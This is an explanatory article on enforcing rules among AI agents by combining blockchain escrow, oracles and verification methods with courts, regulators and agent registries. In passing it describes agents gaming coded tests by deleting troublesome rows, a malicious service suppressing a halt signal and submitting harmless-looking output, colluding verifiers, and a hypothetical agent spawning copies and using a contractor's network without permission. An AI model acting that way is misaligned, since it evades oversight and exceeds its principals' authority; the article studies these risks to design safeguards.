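# Combining blockchain verification with courts, regulators and expert bodies to enforce rules among AI agents

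## What is the hybrid design, and why combine a blockchain with outside institutions?

The hybrid design divides the enforcement of rules among AI agents between a blockchain and human institutions. The blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep together, stores evidence of what the agents did and holds the money at stake. A court, arbitrator, regulator or expert body outside the blockchain makes the binding decisions. An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and takes actions (buying, negotiating, writing code, moving files) for a person or organisation, called its principal, without asking for approval at each step.

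The hybrid design is meant for what some researchers call an agent society, in which many AI agents with different owners find, hire, pay and influence one another without a central operator. A company that runs only its own agents needs little extra machinery to enforce rules, because it writes their instructions, reads their logs and can switch them off, but it has none of these powers over agents that belong to others. To address this gap, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents write the working rules and humans judge breaches.

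### OpenClaw and Moltbook

This literature repeatedly cites two early cases. One is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent released in late 2025. It runs on the user's own hardware, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps, according to the Associated Press's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). Ruan's *Governance by Design* (2026) reported more than 10,700 add-on "skills" in OpenClaw's public registry by March 2026 and over 2 million monthly users. The user figure has not been independently verified, and Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, which has its own blockchain governance proposal. Version 2.0 followed by September, with changes that included security and collaboration, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

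Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where OpenClaw agents post, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta announced in March that it was buying the site. Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents within weeks and claimed roughly 2.8 million by the time of the sale, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected posts and comments from 27 January to 6 October 2026 and found that only 184,909 agents had written at least one, about 12% of the 1.5 million or under 7% of the later claim. The number active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%.

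Wiz, a cloud security firm, found in *Hacking Moltbook* that the 1.5 million accounts had only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script, and humans could post while posing as agents. The genuine agents were also less independent than the site's reputation suggested. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), humans write configuration files that set what each agent believes, how it talks and which topics it takes up. Some owners probably give their agents more latitude than others.

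So Moltbook is at best a partial agent society. Agents with thousands of different owners influence one another there, but they mostly talk, and the site has an operator. Payment between agents developed separately and has a thinner record. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to late 2024, when agents began to make blockchain transactions through the Virtuals Protocol. Ruan lists Coinbase, Google, Visa and Stripe among the backers of x402, a newer protocol for small payments between agents. An open market in which strangers' agents routinely hire one another is still mostly a forecast, but most of the governance proposals are designed for it.

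### The building blocks

A ledger is a list of transactions. A bank keeps its ledger alone, and customers trust it to record every payment, refuse invalid ones and leave old entries unchanged. According to *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), each full member of a blockchain network keeps its own copy of the ledger, checks new transactions against the rules and ignores invalid ones sent by other members. Transactions go into blocks, each with a cryptographic link to the one before, so changes to old entries are easy to spot. Past a certain point, nobody can undo a transaction by ordinary means. Engineers call that point finality, and the term also fits a court ruling that no ordinary appeal can reopen.

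*Blockchain Economics* (Abadi and Brunnermeier, 2018) distinguishes public blockchains, which anyone can join as a record-keeper, from permissioned ones, where only members of a consortium can write to the blockchain. In both kinds, "on-chain" refers to whatever the network's shared program records or executes, and "off-chain" to everything that happens elsewhere.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. In *Contracts Ex Machina*, Werbach and Cornell (2017) define smart contracts as self-executing digital transactions enforced by decentralised cryptography, so no clerk or bailiff has to act. A buyer can use one for escrow, locking up money until a condition is met or someone settles a dispute. A seller can also lock up a deposit, called a stake, as a guarantee of good conduct. Losing some or all of the stake as a penalty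 is called slashing.

A smart contract can read only what is on the chain, so if it depends on outside information, it needs a channel, called an oracle, to bring that information in. An insurance contract that pays out after an earthquake, for example, might use an oracle to get a seismograph reading. An oracle can also deliver an arbitrator's ruling, which is more relevant here. The information usually arrives as an attestation, which is a signed claim. Anyone can check who signed it, but the signature does not show whether the claim is true. Some smart contracts also have an admin key, a signing key that lets its holder pause, change or override the program, which gives the holder more power over the money than the ordinary rules suggest.

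### One small dispute in five steps

Suppose one firm's agent hires another firm's agent to clean a dataset for $1,000. The buyer's agent puts the money in escrow, and the seller's agent sends back a file. The buyer objects that the seller's agent deleted several thousand genuine customer records along with the duplicates. The seller replies that its agent followed the instructions it received.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, covers almost exactly this kind of deal. A job passes through four states: open, funded, submitted and terminal. The client funds the job and the provider submits the work. Only an evaluator can then mark the job complete, and the evaluator can also reject it. The program can confirm that the evaluator signed, but it cannot check whether the evaluator looked at the file.

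Enforcing the bargain takes five steps: identify the actor, record the act, raise a dispute, decide it, and carry out the decision.

A signature on the ledger proves that whoever holds a particular key accepted the job, and perhaps that the same key took on forty jobs before, but it doesn't prove which firm holds the key. A test in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) compared public records of x402 payments with the evidence a financial institution would want. The records showed the payer, recipient, amount and period of validity, but not the identity of the agent's operator or any mandate from a principal. An entry in an on-chain registry would only partly help, since it shows that someone made the entry but not that they had the right to. Credentials can also be exposed, as on Moltbook, where Wiz could reach about 1.5 million access tokens, each of them in effect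 an agent's proof of identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that anyone with a valid token could act as that agent. Tying a key to a firm takes an institution that has checked the connection, such as a certificate authority or a company register.

The blockchain can record the time and amount of the payment, the terms that both agents signed, and a short cryptographic fingerprint of the delivered file, so that neither side can later swap in another version. The file itself normally stays off-chain. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a proposal for supervising agents, follows this pattern by keeping raw records in the regulator's database and putting only compact commitments to them on a permissioned blockchain, which saves storage. The fingerprint can show that a file is the one delivered, but not how good it is.

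Code can also handle most of the work of raising a dispute. The escrow contract can include a challenge window, a period in which the buyer may object before the result takes effect. If the buyer's agent objects in time, the contract freezes the $1,000; otherwise it pays the seller. Neither firm has to trust the other to freeze the money. But someone still has to notice the missing records before the window closes, and someone has to tell the seller's principal that a case is open.

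A person or body, called the forum, then has to decide whether this file is what the buyer ordered. The forum may be a court, an arbitral tribunal, a regulator, an expert panel or a jury. It has to read the instructions, examine both versions of the data and perhaps find out what counts as a duplicate in the buyer's line of business. Besides reaching a sound opinion, it needs binding authority, the power to make a decision that the parties must obey and that others will enforce. A smart contract can give a forum control over the escrow, but it cannot oblige a bank or a foreign court to respect the forum's decision.

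A ruling can be carried out quickly against money the parties have already deposited. The forum signs the ruling, an oracle passes it to the contract, and the contract returns the $1,000 to the buyer or releases it to the seller, without the loser's consent. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, the on-chain program similarly records arbitration outcomes, slashes stakes and revokes agents' permissions. But if the buyer had already passed the bad file on to its own clients and lost far more than $1,000, the contract would hold no other money to cover the loss. To recover the rest, the buyer would need a judgment against the seller's firm and a state that will collect on it.

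### Why not code alone?

One school of thought holds that code could do most of this without the institutions. The legal scholars Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright coined the term "lex cryptographica" for such a system, which they define, as quoted in a review of their book *Blockchain and the Law*, as "rules administered through self-executing smart contracts and decentralized (autonomous) organizations". According to Fortune's (2018) summary of the book, code determines the outcome of a dispute where legislators or judges used to. In *Property Without Law*, Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues argue that smart contracts can create rights that behave like property without any legal backing, and that these rights are easier to tailor in advance and stronger afterwards because courts cannot adjust their enforcement.

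That strength helps only if the code reaches the right answer, which is hard in the dataset job. Without an outside judge, an escrow contract that pays when a file arrives lets the seller send rubbish, and one that pays when the buyer approves lets the buyer keep a good file and refuse to pay. The parties could instead agree on a coded test, such as checking that no row appears twice and every date has the right format, but an agent can pass that test by deleting every row that gives it trouble. Better tests help, and a test may be enough for some jobs, such as a mathematical proof that a program can check line by line, but most paid work has qualities that nobody wrote down beforehand.

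The contract also cannot determine intent. A misread instruction and a deliberate fraud can produce the same file, but a court would treat them very differently. If the seller claims that the buyer supplied the wrong dataset, the contract cannot check the claim because the relevant facts are off-chain.

Economists reached a related conclusion before AI agents were a common concern. In slides marked preliminary, Abadi and Brunnermeier distinguish ownership, which a ledger can transfer, from possession, which the previous holder must hand over and an outside body must enforce. For example, a ledger entry can make someone the owner of a house without removing the people who live there. *Distributed Ledger Privacy* (2019) makes the same point that a transfer can be final on the chain while ownership of the physical asset has not changed.

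The slides extend this with a model in which an enforcer, such as a government, dislikes enforcing contracts and can bribe the record-keepers to cooperate, perhaps by erasing the title to land it wants to seize. Adding record-keepers does not make the network harder to corrupt in this model, because the enforcer sets the bribes and keeps the falsification small enough to escape notice. A blockchain with many record-keepers also cannot punish someone who breaks a promise, because free entry leaves the record-keepers with no lasting relationship through which to do so. Abadi and Brunnermeier conclude that an open blockchain is a poor fit for land registries and consumer debt. Currency is the exception, because owning it is the same as possessing it. Arruñada's *Blockchain's Struggle to Deliver Impersonal Exchange* analyzes contract and property and reaches a compatible view, that blockchain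 applications will continue to rely on specialists, including the state, to complete and enforce deals.

The seller's promise to clean the data is of this kind. Escrow gets around the problem by backing the promise with money already on the ledger, where ownership and possession are the same, or almost the same, since a digital dollar is itself a promise by the company that issued it. I think this is most of the case for the hybrid design.

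The ledger cannot enforce the promise itself, but it can enforce payment from the deposit, so automatic enforcement is limited to the amount deposited.

### Why not courts alone?

The buyer probably won't sue across a border to recover $1,000. Koulu (2016), in *Blockchains and Online Dispute Resolution*, observed that e-commerce disputes seldom reach the public courts, and examined smart contracts as an alternative to court enforcement. Courts are also slow compared with software, so an agent that does bad work can take on many more jobs between the claim and the judgment.

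A lawsuit needs a named defendant, but the buyer may have only a cryptographic key to identify the other party. Chaffer and colleagues argue that existing law presupposes identifiable actors, bounded actions and review after the fact, and that agents strain all three assumptions. Their best example is identity shedding, in which an owner redeploys an agent under a new identity. The agent's learning and accumulated capital carry over, while its liabilities, sanctions and bad reputation stay with the old identity. Shell companies with nothing to seize pose the same problem. Maritime law faced a version of it centuries ago, when shipowners were distant or unknown, and made the vessel itself liable. Chaffer and colleagues are promoting their own infrastructure, but the comparison with shell companies holds up without it.

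Small disputes may need neither a court nor a blockchain. Online marketplaces and card companies settle them every day with an ordinary database and a complaints desk, and either could hold the $1,000. In Abadi and Brunnermeier's model, a central record-keeper stays honest if it has enough future business to lose by cheating. The case for a blockchain is stronger where the threat of losing business is weak, or where firms in several countries cannot agree on whom to trust with the records. Moltbook again gives some idea of the risk of a central database. Within minutes, Wiz found a key that let anyone read and rewrite every table in the site's production database, including the record of which agent had posted what. A blockchain would have made such rewriting conspicuous, but it would not have helped agents whose own keys had leaked.

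Joining the two halves also creates a weak point where a ruling enters the chain. Somebody has to hold the key that turns an arbitrator's decision into a payment, and a thief who steals it can empty the escrow with a fake ruling. An outside forum can also enforce selectively, much like the government in the economists' model. If the contract pays out at once and the loser then wins an appeal, the original payment may already be final, in which case someone has to find another $1,000 to correct the outcome.

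## What can a blockchain verify about an agent's conduct?

A blockchain can check by itself that a signature matches a key, that an account holds enough money, that a deadline has passed, and that two pieces of data are identical. For anything else, such as the quality of the cleaned dataset, somebody outside the chain has to examine the work and submit a result, and the smart contract can only check the result's form. The value of the result depends on how the work was examined.

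The five methods below are ordered roughly from the narrowest claim about the work to the broadest. A mathematical proof is much more certain than a person's opinion, but a person can answer questions that nobody knows how to express as a proof.

### Five ways to check a piece of work

The cheapest check compares hashes, which are cryptographic fingerprints that identify a delivered file. Anyone with a copy of the file can recompute its hash and compare it with the one on the chain. They don't need to trust the seller, but somebody has to keep the file, because nobody can rebuild it from the hash. Ruan and Zhang project that a hash check in AgentCity will use about 8,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum and similar blockchains charge for computation, and that registering a new agent will use 85,000 to 100,000. All their gas figures are estimates from the design, not measurements.

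A hash can also identify software. AgentCity stores a hash of each registered service's code, so a swapped program should show up as a mismatch. But the contract cannot inspect a running program, so another party has to hash the live code and report the result honestly to the contract's checking function. A program that was malicious when its owner registered it will pass every time, because the check identifies the program but does not assess its purpose. Ruan and Zhang list this among the things their design does not guarantee.

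Another method is to have several parties do the same job and compare their results. For an exact computation, such as adding up a column, any disagreement means that someone is wrong. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so comparing their results requires some tolerance. The method assumes that most of the parties are honest and that they don't all make the same mistake. Three full runs cost about three times as much as one, so checking the $1,000 dataset job this way could cost $3,000. A design can save money by repeating the work only when somebody objects.

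A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts inside it, the chip takes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement about it, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This hardware attestation is evidence that a particular program ran on a genuine chip and produced a particular output. Users have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, and researchers have broken into such chips more than once. The operator, who may be the party under suspicion, often has physical access to the machine. Attestation mainly requires suitable hardware and some loss of speed. It doesn't show whether the program is well designed or the agent acts carefully.

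AgentCity relies on off-chain software to halt a suspect service before the blockchain catches up, an interval Ruan and Zhang put at roughly 250 to 6,200 milliseconds. According to their threat analysis, a malicious service runs in the same environment as this software, so it could do harm, suppress the halt signal and then submit a harmless-looking output. Hardware attestation of the whole environment would make this harder, but Ruan and Zhang leave it to future work.

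A zero-knowledge proof can show that a specified program, run on a specified input, gave a specified output, without revealing the input. Users have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not a chip's manufacturer or an honest majority. A smart contract can check a common type of proof for a few hundred thousand gas, but producing the proof usually takes far more computing than running the original program, often thousands of times more. This makes the method hard to apply to a long task by a large language model. Even if the seller paid for such a proof, it would show only that the model ran as described, and a model that ran as described could still have deleted the wrong rows.

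The method works better on narrow claims. The seller could prove that every row in the delivered file also appears in the original and that no two rows are identical, without showing the checker any customer records. It could even prove that it kept one copy of every distinct row. But "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at the same address are distinct rows, and the buyer was paying the seller to decide whether they are the same customer.

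The remaining option is for a person to read the instructions, compare the two files and sign a verdict. On the chain, the signature proves only that the holder of an authorised key approved or rejected the work. Users still have to trust that the reviewer was competent and honest, and the same applies if a jury or an AI judge signs the verdict.

The on-chain part of a review is cheap. Ruan and Zhang estimate that an approval uses about 35,000 gas. Most of the cost is the reviewer's time, which they seem to underprice. They allow 50 units of the system's currency per review, which is about 12 cents at the exchange rate in their table of stakes and $12.50 at the rate in their treasury example. Either amount would pay for very little of a data specialist's time. Reviewers would also miss some problems. Ruan and Zhang estimate that reviewers with a computer science degree and ten hours of training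 would catch a backdoor hidden in a smart contract's logic 30 to 50% of the time.

### AgentCity's three verification types

AgentCity chooses how to check each task based on how checkable its output is. Its contracts treat a project as a network of tasks, and a task cannot begin until the ones it depends on have passed their checks. Before any check, the agent must commit to a Merkle root, a single hash that represents its entire activity log. This stops the agent from rewriting the log once it learns what the reviewers object to.

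Deterministic verification is for outputs with an exact answer, such as a sorted list or a file converted from one format to another. The agent submits a hash and a proof, and the contract checks them. The published pseudocode compares the submission with a value that the contract stored before the work began, so it could pass only an output that somebody had already computed. This looks like a fault in the pseudocode more than in the idea, since a program can confirm that a list is in order without knowing the list beforehand. However, this kind of check would need a separate program for each kind of task.

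Statistical verification is for outputs that vary but can be measured. Three services might label the same text as positive, negative or neutral, and the contract would accept a label that two of them agree on. For lists of names extracted from a document, the example threshold is an overlap of 85%. For numerical estimates, the spread must stay within 5% of the average.

Human-assisted verification covers strategy papers, legal drafts and public statements. The contract keeps the task pending until a human adjudicator signs, while tasks that don't depend on it continue.

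Ruan and Zhang assume the following chances that each type catches a dishonest agent. The paper's later calculations use these figures, which nobody has measured.

| What the agent does | Deterministic | Statistical (two of three) | Human-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps in a different output | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Keeps the right format but changes the meaning | about 0% | 33–67% | 70–90% |
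| Wastes computing resources | about 0% | about 0% | 20–40% |
| Works too slowly | about 0% | 67% | 90% or more |

The dataset dispute belongs in the second row. The file has the right columns and opens without an error, but thousands of customers are missing. A hash check would almost never catch this, because the hash matches the bad file.

The statistical figures also depend on whether the three services are honest and judge independently. Ruan and Zhang assume an honest service has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation. If all three are honest and judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The chance drops to 75% if one service colludes, and to zero if two do, because they outvote the honest one.

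These numbers look too high. They give the chance that at least one honest service notices a manipulation, but a single objection loses a two-of-three vote. Unless one objection is enough to send the task to a human, at least two services have to notice. The chance of that is 50% if all three are honest and 25% if one is colluding, because both of the others then have to notice.

The services may not be independent either. Three services that run on the same language model may share its blind spots, in which case three opinions are little better than one. In Ruan and Zhang's model, perfect correlation lowers the 87.5% figure to 50%. They recommend using models from different providers and, for valuable projects, five services instead of three. Five would cost 1.67 times as much as three, and seven 2.33 times as much.

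None of this has been properly tested. Ruan and Zhang specify the three types in pseudocode and say they plan to implement them and measure the overhead. Their pilot studies used five agents and mock contracts written in Python. The paper also mentions a prototype with a five-agent legislature and dozens of services, but it reports no results from its main experiments, which were still in progress.

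### Public registries for agents

The buyer in the dataset job would probably want to know about the seller's agent before hiring it. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up public registries for this purpose. It reached Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended with data to September 2026, calls it the first broadly deployed on-chain standard for agent identity.

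The standard defines three registries. The identity registry issues each agent a unique token that links to a file describing the agent. The reputation registry holds attestations about the agent, such as feedback from a client. The validation registry holds records of checks on the agent's work, which could come from any of the methods above. The buyer could look up the seller's agent, read what earlier clients reported and see whether anyone had verified its previous jobs.

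These records are useful only to the extent that the entries are honest. A seller could generate a hundred keys in one afternoon and use them to post good reviews that appear to come from a hundred clients. The identity token is also transferable, so an owner could build up a good record and sell it with the agent to someone less careful. A check in the validation registry is only as reliable as the validator, and the buyer has to find out separately who that is.

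Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 identity registrations across 16 blockchains and 432,913 payments through the x402 protocol on Base, a lower-cost network built on top of Ethereum. The ratio of the two counts would mean little, because they cover different networks and an agent can make a payment without registering an identity. Shen and colleagues conclude that adoption is large-scale but economic activity remains limited.

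Many of the half a million registered agents may be inactive, as most Moltbook accounts were. Registration in ERC-8004 costs a transaction fee, which discourages some people from registering agents they won't use, but the fee is small on some networks.

Other payment figures also suggest many transactions but little money. In August 2026 the x402 website displayed 75.41 million transactions over 30 days, worth $24.24 million, or about 32 cents each. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* took a small sample of recent activity on Base and found 1,193 transactions, worth $471 in total, that fitted the pattern of an x402 payment. The median was 10 cents, the largest was $25, and a single recipient accounted for 61% of the transactions. The sample was not random, so it is weak evidence about x402 as a whole. But an outsider could not tell from the public ledger who the operator was,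 what the mandate was, whether payer and recipient were different parties, or whether the payer got anything in return.

### What a contract can enforce, witness or leave to people

The same paper offers the most useful way to sort these questions. It divides what people might want to control into things a contract can enforce, things it can only record, and things people still have to judge.

A contract can enforce any rule that depends only on data it holds. It can refuse a payment above a limit or to a recipient not on a list. It can require signatures from three of five directors and impose a waiting period before anyone raises an agent's spending limit. Shen and colleagues describe several standards that move toward this kind of enforcement. Programmable wallets let an agent act under limits that its owner can revoke, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to limit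 what an agent may spend for a user.

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* adds a way to tie the permission to one exact action. The agent proposes a payment in a fixed format. A separate program, which the agent does not control, checks the proposal against the owner's rules and issues a permit containing the proposal's hash. The permit works only once and expires soon. The payment system recomputes the hash before paying, so if the agent changes the recipient after approval, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails.

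The paper's prototype tested this design and two simpler ones in 48 invented scenarios, 36 of which were attempts at an unauthorised payment. When the agent had direct access to the payment system, all 36 went through. When the agent's own software checked the rules first, 20 went through. The separate permit stopped all 36 and still allowed the eight legitimate payments. No live language model took part, and the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defences, so the perfect score was almost guaranteed. The test is more useful for showing where the check has to happen. Checking the rules inside the agent's own software leaves a gap between the check and the payment, and in the prototype this could let through a payment with a changed recipient or a reused approval.

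When a claim concerns facts outside the blockchain, a contract can confirm only who signed it, when they signed it, and that nobody has altered it since. Such claims include whether a service was delivered, whether a document is true, and whether two trading partners are independent. In four of the 48 scenarios, the payment succeeded but the service never arrived. The two simpler designs marked all four as complete. The permit design left them unresolved, but only because the test supplied a record of the failed delivery, which someone would have to produce in real commerce.

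People still have to decide whether a spending limit was sensible, whether the manager who approved it understood what it allowed, who bears legal responsibility, and what to do about an instruction that was valid but mistaken. A smart contract can send such questions to the right person and record the answers. People also control the contract's admin key, so even the rules it can enforce depend partly on them.

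In the dataset job, the escrow contract can enforce the $1,000 deposit, the deadline and the rule that only the appointed evaluator may release the money. If both agents signed a hash of the instructions at the start, the contract can also reject an altered version. It can log the buyer's claim that the missing records belonged to real customers but cannot verify it, because the claim rests on the buyer's own database, and the seller may dispute it. A person has to decide whether deleting those records was a reasonable reading of "remove the duplicates" and how much to refund, if anything.

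Careful drafting can turn some questions that need human judgment into enforceable rules that a program can check. Suppose the two firms had agreed beforehand that two rows are duplicates only if they carry the same customer number. A program could then count the wrongly deleted rows, and the firms could settle most of the dispute by repeating the computation or checking a proof. However, an agent may follow the definition to the letter even where it gives a silly result, for example by keeping two entries for a customer who registered twice.

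### False inputs and missing records

A contract that acts on a claim it can record but not check depends on whoever reports that claim. Engineers call this the oracle problem. Suppose the evaluator in the dataset job takes a bribe and signs the bad file as complete. Thousands of computers will verify the evaluator's signature, the contract will pay the seller, and the false verdict will be recorded permanently. Permanence may even make matters worse, since other contracts can read the verdict and use it to raise the seller's reputation.

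A contract can partly guard against false reports by taking the middle value from several oracles, requiring them to put up deposits, or leaving time for objections before it acts. These measures make lying harder or riskier, but they help less when the oracles share a source, because five oracles that read the same faulty database will agree with one another. Hardware attestation can show that an oracle passed on a web page unaltered, but not that the page is correct.

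A blockchain can also be accurate in every entry but badly incomplete, because it contains only what somebody submits. AgentCity assumes that all economically significant actions go through its contracts and that its logging software records them faithfully. Its main promise of transparency depends on this assumption. Ruan and Zhang describe a project with 50 services and 150 connections between them. A human inspector would need 12.5 hours to examine it at five minutes per connection, and no outsider could examine it fully if half the services belonged to another company. If every connection were on a public ledger, anyone could reconstruct the whole network, but the ledger would include only the connections that agents register. Two agents that agree on a price in an ordinary chat, or send each other a file over the internet, leave no record on the chain.

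A hash on the chain can show that a record hasn't changed since its owner committed to it, but not that the owner committed to every record. Storing more hashes does not solve this. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* says that testing for completeness requires comparing the records with every place where the agent could have acted, including manual payments and any emergency procedure that bypasses the normal system. An auditor then looks for actions that have no matching entry.

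In the dataset job, the seller's agent might have copied the customer records to a third agent before it delivered the file. The escrow record would still show a funded job, a submitted file and a correct hash. Any evidence of the copying would be in the seller's server logs, and a smart contract cannot make the seller hand them over.

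## How does a penalty reach someone who can be held responsible?

Suppose the buyer in the dataset dispute owes its own clients $40,000 because of the bad file. The escrow contract can return the $1,000 price, but the buyer has to sue somebody to recover the $40,000, and the blockchain gives it only the key that signed the job. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, raised the problem with a similar example of an agent that sells faulty goods or steals a deposit.

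### Why a key pair is not a defendant

A key pair is a secret number for making signatures and a public number for checking them. Anyone can create one in a moment for free. A court has to question or bill the key's holder, which may be a company, a contractor who left last year, or five people who share the key.

The agent behind the key is no easier to identify. Its owner can run fifty copies under fifty keys, delete the copy that did the work, or start again with an empty wallet and a clean record, which is the identity shedding that Chaffer and colleagues describe. Sgantzos and Ferrara (2026), in *Ricardian-TEA*, warn of the opposite problem, in which credentials still work after the agent's mandate has ended and nobody supervises it. They call these "orphaned identities".

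*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A user asks an assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's home because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. No company or user will claim the agent named in the logs, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

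The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity the law might want. "Thin" identity ties an agent's action to a human, while "thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the systems themselves. The buyer needs only thin identity, because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot owe the $40,000.

Courts have had little trouble assigning responsibility when they know which company is involved and the claimant doesn't have to work out who is behind a blockchain wallet. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two such cases. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's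 agent.

### Proposed links from agent to owner

AgentCity's marketplace links every agent to a human through what Ruan and Zhang call an inherited ownership chain, and sanctions go to that human. The word "inherited" suggests that an agent created by another agent would be linked to the same human as its creator. A "Registrar" binds each new agent to a principal. It is one of several clerk agents that the system supplies at launch. Clerks cannot vote or hold stakes, and only human principals can change the underlying contracts.

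All this depends on how well the Registrar checks that the human exists and agreed to be responsible. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trusted and leave relaxing that assumption to future work. Their broader argument, that accountable owners will produce a well-behaved population of agents, also assumes that most owners are reasonable, but a victim is usually trying to reach an owner who is not.

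Chaffer and colleagues focus on stopping owners from escaping an agent's bad record. They propose a "soulbound" credential, a token that would carry the agent's mandate and compliance history wherever the agent runs. Unlike an ERC-8004 identity token, it could not be transferred. The agent would control its own identifier but would need valid credentials to access regulated markets. In practice, the bodies those markets accept as issuers would decide when to issue and revoke credentials.

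A soulbound token stops an owner from selling the credential separately, but the owner could still sell the secret key that controls the whole wallet. The owner could also abandon the wallet and apply for another credential, unless the issuer recognises the applicant. If sub-agents cannot share their parent's token, each needs its own credential or a mandate that leads back to the parent. Chaffer and colleagues point to new inheritance-based identity standards for this. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI or agents, only two of which were final.

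A state register settles who issues the identity, and Hadfield's version also lets the state withdraw it. She described an off switch as a governance problem in a 2023 talk, *Building an Off Switch for AI*. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, develops the idea for frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time. Developers would have to register them, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using a model without checking its registration. Employers already have to check that new workers may work in the country, and banks have to check that a business is properly registered. If the government suspended a registration, buyers would have to stop using the model, and nobody would have to find the computers it runs on. The suspension could perhaps take effect from the next request if buyers' software checked the registration every time.

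The same article proposes registration for autonomous agents, which suits the dataset job better. Suspending a model would stop every agent that runs on it, possibly including the buyer's own. Suspending a single agent is more precise, but the agent could keep operating through sub-agents unless their entries lapse with its own. Either kind of suspension only prevents future business. It does nothing about the $40,000, though the register may list someone to sue. According to Hadfield, the United States has no registration regime specific to AI, while China has them for algorithms and chatbots.

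Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose the owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. A national registry would also hold the A-corp's public keys, so a counterparty could check a signature in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate.

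The owner gives a master key to an AI manager, which issues limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent read network settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. The manager can revoke any token, and tokens can expire automatically. A copy of an agent acts either with the A-corp's authority or with no legal authority, so nobody has to decide whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen. The A-corp is liable for everything done under its credentials. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp cannot use this defense for a sub-agent. This is the clearest treatment of sub-agents in any of these proposals, but it is harsh, because one carelessly broad token puts all of the A-corp's assets at risk.

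Arbel and colleagues advise against using a blockchain for any of this. They argue that blockchain applications are designed for anonymity and to work without the government, whereas an A-corp exists to connect agents with known people so that the government can act. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* instead proposes a decentralised, programmable blockchain registry with tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, and standard registration adds legal protections that reward owners for identifying themselves. The hybrid design could work with either kind of registry, because the escrow contract only needs an oracle that reports which keys are in good standing.

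Blycha and colleagues would register the agent as a legal object, much as a car is registered to a keeper, and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture relies on an independent legal registry, with government in a central role. Machine-readable legal terms stay attached to the agent, and software evaluates them whenever the agent acts. Revocation, which they also call a "legal kill switch", ends the agent's authority, though the program might keep running. Their definition of an agent includes its copies and any other agents it creates, so a sub-agent would not fall outside the scheme merely because it is new. Their open questions include the registry's governance, its basis in legislation and empirical validation.

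### From the wallet to the court

Suppose the seller's agent works for an A-corp and the buyer wants its $40,000. The buyer starts with the seller's wallet address, which the escrow contract recorded.

The next requirement is a credential that ties the wallet to someone who can be held responsible. Sgantzos and Ferrara propose a Ricardian contract, a legal document paired with code. The prose states what the agent may do, the parameters set its limits, and the code enforces them. The human principal signs the contract, the agent signs with its key, and the blockchain stores a hash of the prose. They built versions on two test networks, where the delay was at most 1.4 seconds per transaction.

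They also prove that an agent cannot switch to a different legal text and keep the same on-chain identity, provided nobody can find two texts with the same hash. But this doesn't stop an owner with a bad record from using a new text to get a new identity. Sgantzos and Ferrara require collateral for every identity, which would make a hundred new ones expensive, but the owner needs only one. The principal also signs with another key, so somebody still has to establish whose key it is.

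The buyer looks up the key in the registry and finds the A-corp that can be held responsible, along with the scope of the agent's authority if the registry publishes it. The sub-agent that deleted the customer records may no longer exist, but investigators can trace its token back to the master key. The buyer can then sue the A-corp, and a court can order it to hand over its server logs.

Whether the buyer gets paid depends on what the A-corp owns. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners risk only what they put in. If the A-corp has $5,000, the buyer can collect $5,000. To collect the other $35,000, the buyer has to persuade the court to "pierce the veil" and hold the owners personally liable. Courts may do so when owners gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Owners are also liable for wrongdoing they personally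 ordered, and the maker of a harmful AI system may be liable for negligence. If none of this applies, the buyer bears the rest of the loss.

Arbel and colleagues accept that result for two reasons. Limited liability would encourage owners to register, and making an owner pay for harm that nobody could practicably have prevented has no deterrent effect. But they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

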